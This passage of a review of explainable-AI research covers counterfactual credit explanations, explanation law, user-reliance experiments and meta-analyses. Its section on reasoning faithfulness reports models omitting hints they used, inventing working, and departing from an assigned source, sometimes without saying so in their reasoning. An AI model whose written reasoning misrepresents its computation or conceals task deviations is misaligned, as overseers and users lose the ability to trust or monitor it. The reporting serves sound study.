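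The search should therefore depend on the applicant's goal. To help someone contest a decision, the software should consider any data that might be wrong, including past records. To help someone reapply, it should consider only what can still change, which may include how long ago a payment was late. If the bank counted only late payments from the last three years, and the older one was nearly three years old, the best advice might be to wait a few months and earn 7.5 thousand more. To find that answer, the software would need the dates of the late payments as well as their number.

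Someone who reapplies also needs a margin above the threshold. An income of 50 with two late payments gives a score of exactly 1, so if the bank raises its threshold to 1.1, it will refuse the same person again even though they did what the letter suggested. A counterfactual describes a decision the bank has already made, but applicants could easily read it as a promise about the next one.

A company can also exploit the fact that several counterfactuals are true. If it would rather not discuss one of its inputs, it can choose a distance that keeps this input out of the answer. Giving several counterfactuals, together with a list of all the data it used, makes this harder. The bank could write to the refused applicant:

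> We used your income and your number of late payments. You scored 0.2 and needed 1. We would have approved you with an income of £50,000 and the same late payments, or on your present income with no late payments. Please tell us if our record of a late payment is wrong, but correcting only one would not have changed the decision.

This explanation can be short and still tell the applicant which data the bank used because the bank has only two inputs. With 200, the bank would again have to choose which ones to leave out.

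### American lenders have to give reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down has to send them an adverse-action notice. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

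The reasons can still be very brief. The regulation's official commentary suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The refused applicant's notice might list "number of late payments" and "income". The lender doesn't have to say how much more income would have been enough, or that one fewer late payment would not have changed the decision.

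The commentary also describes ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. For the refused applicant, the first method gives −0.75 for late payments and −0.4 for income, the same figures as SHAP. For the second, suppose applicants who only just passed averaged an income of 45 and 1.6 late payments, which gives a score of exactly 1. The refused applicant is 0.6 points behind them on income and 0.2 behind on late payments. The main reason is therefore late payments under the first method but income under the second. This hardly matters if the bank lists both, but if a model has 200 inputs and the notice has room for four, the choice of method can determine which of them the applicant hears about.

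The legal position has become less clear since 2025. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, had taken the view that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complicated their model is, and so may not use a model whose decisions they can't explain in this way. In a second circular, from 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the sample form if that wasn't the real one.

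The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents in total. The first appears in the CFPB's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, and the second in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. The law did not change, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they no longer have an official statement of what this requires when they use a black-box model. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises lawyers who represent consumers, has explained how those lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

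The CFPB has since changed Regulation B too. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of them concerns the notices, but one affects what people can do with them. The regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a lender could be discriminating if a neutral-looking rule put a protected group at a disadvantage. An applicant who learns that their address counted against them, and suspects that using addresses this way mostly hurts people of their ethnicity, now has a weaker case. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) criticises the new rule.

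### A second European right, with uncertain dates

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so it may not apply when a loan officer considers a score before refusing an applicant. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly covers such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (*Article 86*, European Commission AI Act Service Desk). The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

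*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian consumer protection ministry, notes that credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions. To make up for this, the project behind the report produced one manual for companies and one for consumers. The CJEU was first asked to interpret Article 86 in November 2024, in the case Yettel Bulgaria.

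Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so people like CK will continue to rely on the GDPR. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" should still apply to the AI Act. BEUC wants companies to explain decisions without being asked and to give reasons whenever they refuse an explanation. It also wants explanations to let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to the authorities.

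The last demand seems too optimistic. A company is unlikely to tell a customer that its data are biased, and may not know it. An explanation detailed enough to show that nobody had validated a model properly would be hard to keep as brief as the CJEU requires. An authority that can compare thousands of decisions is much better placed to find such faults.

It isn't entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Austrian project's *Consumer manual* (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act generally applies from that date. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed several parts of the Act. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 86 is not among them. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems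 as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. So the right seems to exist already, but until December 2027 a bank could argue that it doesn't apply because the bank has no high-risk system.

If a system was in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, its operators come under the Act only once they change its design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using an old scoring model unchanged without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

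| | GDPR | US adverse-action notice | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions made entirely by automated means | Refusals of credit, automated or not | Significant decisions based on a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes them |
| Who has to explain | The company that controls the data, including a scoring company | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
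| Required content | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Specific main reasons | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Position in late 2026 | In force | In force, but without the guidance on algorithms | Apparently in force since August, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 |

### Whether people understand, contest or act

These laws assume that people who receive a proper explanation will understand it and be able to use it. The CJEU based its judgment on the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR, and BEUC relies on that judgment and other case law. Neither cites a test on people who received an explanation.

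Some experimental evidence supports the CJEU's suggestion about counterfactuals, but it concerns which explanations people prefer. The participants in Ahn and Alikhani's survey who favoured counterfactual explanations of a refused loan were only imagining the refusal, and they did not have to spot a mistake, write a complaint or apply again.

Researchers could test understanding fairly easily by giving people an explanation of one refusal and asking what the bank would decide in a slightly different case, such as an income of 45 and one late payment. The score in that case is 1.3, so the bank would approve. People who had seen the formula could work this out, but people who knew only that an income of 50 would have been enough with two late payments could not, because they wouldn't know how much a late payment counts. A person might therefore find the counterfactual clearer and still understand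 less about the bank's model. This wouldn't matter to many applicants, since they only want to know about their own case.

Whether explanations help people contest refusals is harder to measure, because more complaints are not necessarily better. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, ten of them because of wrong data. If a new kind of letter raises the number of complaints from ten to 30, the letter has helped only if some of the additional complaints come from the ten people refused because of wrong data. A good explanation would lead people to contest wrong refusals and spare them the effort of contesting correct ones.

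Individual explanations will probably help refused applicants catch wrong data much more often than bad models, though this is an inference from evidence about other recipients and other tasks. Applicants know whether they paid a bill on time, so an explanation that mentions two late payments gives them something they can check, just as the heatmaps at Siemens did for the inspectors. They have no similar way to check whether the bank gives late payments too much weight. Heatmaps did little to protect even the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from a biased model, and an applicant who sees a single decision is unlikely to do better.

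The largest gap in the evidence is what people do after they receive an explanation. Participants at Bhatt and colleagues' workshop feared that explanations would mainly help experienced applicants, but this was only a prediction. A lender could test it by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either the usual list of reasons or that list plus a counterfactual. It could then record who complained, whose refusal it overturned, and who reapplied successfully, and check whether people with less money or education benefited as much as the rest. It would also need to follow the new borrowers for a few years, since someone who reaches an income of 50 by taking a second job for six months may be no more likely to repay the loan.

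## Chatbot users reading the model's own explanations

Someone using a chatbot can ask why, object to the reply and ask for a simpler version, whereas a refused loan applicant usually gets one letter and no way to ask a follow-up question. The language model also writes fluent prose for that person and question, which is much of what Miller's review recommended.

However, a chatbot's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The SHAP values for the bank's formula are calculated from the formula itself. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, one likely word after another, and no step checks the explanation against the computation that produced the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "explanation" to mean the details that support a chatbot's answer, without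 assuming that the model relied on them.

Many newer models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. A summary puts users one step further from the model's computation than the trace would.

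### How confident the model is and how confident its readers become

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how confident it is in an answer. Users normally don't see this figure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) compared it with the confidence of people who had read only the model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions and estimated how likely the model's answers were to be right.

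One way to judge such estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see which has the higher confidence. Guessing would favor the right answer half the time. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o mini. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer in only 59% to 60% of pairs. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

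People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may have been partly reasonable, because Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and people used to easier questions would expect the models to get more than 50% to 63% right. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

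In a second round, 179 of the participants saw answers of three lengths. The shortest were bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. People became more confident as the text got longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, people had given the right one the higher confidence rating in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference probably due to chance.

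The length of an explanation may matter less for what people do. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI in 88.7% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. When they had a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked, the figures were 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%. Showing the reasoning increased agreement even though people had a good reason to disagree, but extensive reasoning made no clear difference compared with brief reasoning.

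In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's real confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis used responses already collected to simulate a chatbot that adjusts its wording, and the researchers didn't test a real one. The matched wording also didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

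Language models seldom word their answers this carefully on their own. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no expression of doubt in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong more often (64%) than answers that didn't (40%), but a user who accepted every confident-sounding answer would still make many mistakes.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested what people do with a chatbot's answer. Their 308 American participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. GPT-4o had written Theta's answers and explanations in advance, and the links to sources came from the search engine Perplexity. The last column of the table averages over right and wrong answers.

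| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations led people to accept more answers of both kinds. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

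Sources alone gave the best results here, but that depends on how often the chatbot is right. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would make correct decisions in 72% of cases with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Accepting every answer would make them right in 90% of cases. Explanations alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 75% of the time. Current models are much more accurate than GPT-4o on many kinds of question, so explanations may now improve people's decisions more often, simply because they make people more likely to agree with the chatbot.

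Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source may simply have been more careful. All the links were real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they provide little support for the answer. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that citing sources increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but the answers people trusted were not always the better ones.

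Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by including facts that refuted the answer. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, so Brazil had just under half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

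### Evidence in the same window

People may check more if they don't have to follow a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check with the help of Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model. Everyone saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two boxes that opened to show the evidence it had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was uncertain. Participants could use the verdict or do more research.

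| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance, so the explanations did not clearly cause over-reliance. But people who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people opened none of it. Having the evidence in the same window probably helped, but Warren and colleagues had also told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants could also choose more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

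Extracts from a source can also save time without making people less careful. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some an explanation written by the open model GPT-OSS-20B. People with the paragraphs were faster than people with the whole article and about as accurate. People with the explanations were also faster, but they noticed fewer of the errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify each fact, including the false ones, though it sometimes explained why a fact was wrong instead. Asking it to look for errors might have worked better.

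More detailed evidence can change attitudes without changing behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for asking questions about research papers, which matches each claim in an answer with its evidence. People trusted the language model less when they used this interface, but how much they relied on the answers did not clearly change.

### Reasoning traces and warnings of uncertainty

Palod and colleagues gave problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to 125 people with a high-school education, who were unlikely to be able to solve them. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw arguments for the answers, written by another model, DeepSeek V3, and another group saw V3's arguments for and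 against them. Showing both sides resembles Miller's proposal to present evidence for and against each option.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

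Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, which made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides made the fewest mistakes about wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

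The layout of a trace may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for the errors. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they identified the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound ones. With a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although slightly more people preferred this format overall. Each figure rests on fewer than 50 judgments. All the final answers were right before the researchers planted the errors, so the experiment tested whether people could find a bad step, not whether they would reject a wrong answer.

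The preference for plans is a reason to be cautious about user ratings of new designs. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B divide its reasoning into self-contained steps that users can check and correct separately. Users rated this more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. The design seems sensible, but Lim and colleagues' participants also liked formats in which they often saw errors that weren't there.

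Another approach is to show how uncertain the model is about each part of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions, with explanations. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages below are the researchers' estimates, adjusted for differences between people and between questions.

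| Where the uncertainty appeared | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% |
| One figure for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| A figure for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Red shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% |

Shading words was meant to make people more careful, but it increased their overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, possibly because they took the unshaded words as safe. Figures for each step didn't change agreement, but people who saw them opened fewer links and did fewer web searches. None of the displays improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's overconfidence may partly explain this, because it could leave wrong answers without a warning.

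The newest of these models is GPT-5, and several are much older, so the experiments are better evidence about how people respond to fluent text than about how often current chatbots mislead them. More accurate models give people fewer wrong answers to accept, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. None of the experiments settles which effect is larger.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

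Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time, although other work has found them more faithful than ordinary models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a hint that the answer was 4 and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it. Models also make mistakes in their written working and then use the right value without noting the correction. One calculated the long side of a triangle as 16 and later used the correct length, 13. Unfaithful reasoning occurs without hints too. Karvonen and colleagues cite models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support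 each answer.

The faithfulness of the reasoning varies by model and task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested what models do when they have to follow a source that they might object to. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning usually didn't mention this. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. Less is public about the newest models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI used different methods to get the results they do publish.

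### Checking an answer with an unfaithful explanation

Like the highlighted path through a maze, a written explanation can help someone check an answer even if the explanation is unfaithful. Theta's explanation of the right answer to the Brazil question gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 440 million for South America. A user can look up both figures and divide one by the other. If the figures are correct, so is the answer, even if the model produced it before using any figures.

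To help, an explanation has to contain something the user can check, and the user has to check it. Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't verify a physics derivation, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants accepted the wrong answer about Brazil, or one like it, even though the explanation contained the contradiction. For many factual questions, a relevant passage from a reliable source is probably more useful than an argument, because the passage exists independently of the model, which can argue for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

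Careful checking can also mislead readers if the written working differs from what the model did. A reader who notices that the side of the triangle is not 16 may reject a correct final answer. People made the same mistake in the chocolate experiment when a misplaced box led them to reject a correct verdict.

### Judging the model by its explanation

Someone who wants to know whether a model is biased, or whether it will handle the next case properly, needs a faithful explanation. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses an applicant and gives two late payments as the reason. The applicant can check whether the payments were late. But if the applicant's address had influenced the model, the explanation would be misleading even if the payments were late, and nobody could tell by reading it.

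Many users nevertheless treat such text as an account of what the model did. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine interpreted its responses as at least somewhat faithful explanations of how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the response proceeded step by step, others because it cited sources. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. DeepSeek V3 had written those arguments, but a different model, DeepSeek R1, had produced the answer.

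Companies can also design a chatbot's visible "thinking" to shape users' impressions of it. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot for personal problems displayed supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts, or no thoughts before it replied. These displays changed how empathetic and trustworthy people found the chatbot.

Readers can still find clues about a model in its written reasoning. Claude Sonnet argued that a source was misinformation when its task was to follow that source. A reader who knew the task would notice the problem, but one who saw only the reasoning might think the model was being responsible. Any problem that readers find in the reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

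A better test is to change the detail that might have influenced the model and see whether the answer changes. The bank could submit the same application with a different address. A chatbot user who suspects the model is just agreeing with them can ask again in a new conversation without giving their own opinion. One comparison doesn't prove much, since a model can give different answers to the same question. A bank can easily repeat the test many times, but few chatbot users will.

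## What the experiments show when pooled

Heatmaps made the inspectors at Siemens more accurate, but GPT-4's written reasons made no clear difference to people judging tutors. With results this varied, anyone can find an experiment that supports their view of explanations. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average and estimates how much of the variation between their results is not due to chance.

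*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. On average, people made slightly better decisions when AI advice came with an explanation than when it didn't, but the difference was smaller in the most reliable experiments.

### Which experiments Haag included

Haag searched three databases, followed citations to and from the relevant articles, and kept experiments in which people saw an explanation while making decisions that were either right or wrong. The explanation had to be a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation or an example-based explanation. Each experiment also needed a comparison group of different people who received advice without an explanation, or no advice.

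These conditions make the experiments easier to compare, but they exclude some of the evidence from earlier sections. The studies of dermatologists and sonographers don't qualify, because the same people saw the advice both with and without explanations. The written explanations that most chatbots give don't belong to any of the three types. Haag also dropped eight articles whose authors did not reply to a request for missing figures.

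### From accuracy to a standardised difference

Some tasks are harder than others, and people's scores vary more on some than on others. Meta-analyses therefore convert each result into a common unit:

standardised difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary from person to person. In a 2021 experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people predicted from census data whether someone had a high income. They were right 73% of the time when the AI's advice came with a rule explaining it and 70% when it didn't. The standard deviation was 10.6 points, so the standardised difference is 3 ÷ 10.6 = 0.28. On a second task, predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 60%. The standard deviation was 7 points, so the standardised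 difference is −0.55.

These figures come from an earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). Its data also show a drawback of the unit. A gain of six points in judging the fat content of meals counts as 0.50, while a gain of eight points in choosing insulin doses counts as 1.36, because people's scores varied much less on the insulin task.

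### About one percentage point

The last column of the table converts Haag's results back into percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval | Points of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained advice instead of no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| Explained instead of unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
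| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.8 |

The first row includes 4,589 participants and the second 7,706. Explained advice was clearly better than no advice, but most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. Someone making 100 decisions would get about one more right with explained AI advice than with the same advice unexplained.

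Even this small gain doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because a general push towards agreement, like the one in the used-car experiment, could produce all of it. With an AI that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, people who become 1.5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice gain 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9 points of accuracy. With an AI that is right half the time, they would gain nothing. The pooled average therefore depends partly on the accuracy of the AIs the researchers chose. Haag could not test for this because too few studies reported the necessary figures.

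Haag and an assistant rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool from medical research. Its criteria include whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The gain from explanations grew with the risk of bias, from 0.05 in the low-risk studies to 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the four high-risk studies, the average gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

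The estimate for the low-risk studies is about half the overall one. Its loss of significance alone would mean little, because a smaller set of studies gives a less certain average. Haag was also fairly lenient, rating studies as low-risk even if the researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance. The low-risk results are still compatible with a gain of up to 1.4 points, which could be worth having if explanations cost nothing to produce and took no effort to read.

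### Types of explanation

| Type of explanation | Difference from unexplained advice | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had an effect that is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance. The evidence is too thin to support Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect accuracy, because counterfactual explanations could be lowering accuracy by more than two points or raising it by two. The counterfactual category also includes rules like those in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, which state what would keep the prediction the same and are close to the opposite of a counterfactual.

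Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, an idea known as cognitive fit. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to check the AI's answer. But Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test either idea.

### How much the results vary

In the comparison with unexplained advice, about half of the variation between results was due to something other than chance. When Haag left out the five most extreme results, that share fell to 15%, while the average effect stayed at about 0.10. Explanations may therefore have a similar, small effect in most of the experiments. However, removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike, and designers may learn most from the exceptions.

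Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, or from about six points worse to seven points better if the standard deviation is 10. An organisation that adds explanations to its own system can't assume the result will be close to the average.

Some of the most favourable experiments are also missing from Haag's reference list, including the maze experiments and the one at Siemens. Another is reported in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), where 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal and performed better with explanations. Adding these experiments would probably raise the average. The 48 factory workers would carry little weight among thousands of online participants, even though their results are more useful to a factory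 manager.

### Two other meta-analyses

Schemmer and colleagues had only nine articles to analyze. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They analyzed 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Vaccaro and colleagues | Haag |
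| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles | 9 | 74 | 27 |
| People with an AI, compared with people alone | 0.59 (explained advice) | 0.64 (any AI help) | 0.52 (explained advice) |
| Explained advice, compared with unexplained | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | No significant difference | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

All three meta-analyses found that people did better with an AI than without one, and none found that explanations added much. Haag's average and Schemmer and colleagues' are nearly the same, but only Haag's is statistically significant, because Haag had more data. The meta-analyses share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

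They also don't agree on what counts as an explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews and law-school questions, one group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Schemmer and colleagues counted this group as having received an explanation, while Haag counted it as having received unexplained advice. Haag's choice is closer to how most people use the word, but it sets a higher baseline for explanations to improve on, since many of Bansal and colleagues' participants found the confidence figure useful.

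Schemmer and colleagues also compared types of data. Explained advice was much better than no advice for tasks with text (0.72), but made no difference for tasks with tables of figures (0.01). Seven of the eight results for tables come from predicting what criminal defendants would do, such as whether they would be arrested again. The eighth, from Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, was clearly positive (0.78). The difficulty may be in predicting people's future behaviour, which no explanation lets anyone check. Loan officers also have to make such predictions, so the poor results may apply to them too.

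Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with an AI to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse (an effect size of −0.23). It did better than both when people were more accurate than the AI (0.46), and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments in which people classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with an AI that scored 73%. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with an AI that also scored 73%, so they would have done better by copying the AI's answers.

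Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations and study how to divide work between people and AI. Their test is less direct than Haag's, which compared groups within the same experiment. Theirs largely compares experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, and these may differ in many other ways, such as how hard the task was.

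### Explanations and feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the way researchers run experiments makes the results too pessimistic. They reexamined Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 studies and found that only ten told any participants the right answers as they worked. The typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never found out how well they or the AI had done.

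When people were given explanations, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone if the people also got this feedback (0.30), but did clearly worse if they didn't (−0.31). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because people need to see explanations of both right and wrong answers, and know which answers were right, before they can learn which explanations to believe.

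The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so the tasks with feedback may have suited explanations better. Even if Berger and colleagues are right, many recipients can't get such feedback. A factory can re-examine its circuit boards within days, but a loan officer waits years to learn who repaid, and never learns whether the refused applicants would have.

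### How many papers test explanations on people

A meta-analysis can only include experiments that someone has run, and Suh and colleagues found studies with people in only 0.7% of 18,254 papers on explainability. They first searched titles and abstracts for phrases that suggested an evaluation with people, which left 253 papers. They read these, set 16 aside as off topic, and found a study with people in 128. The other 109 had none, in some cases because the researchers considered their method explainable by design.

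The true share is probably much higher, because the search could easily miss studies. It matched "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "user study" or "participants". Keywords were also unreliable in Haag's search, where they led to only ten of the 27 articles and citations led to the other 17. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reports preliminary results of another review, which includes 229 articles on experiments with people.

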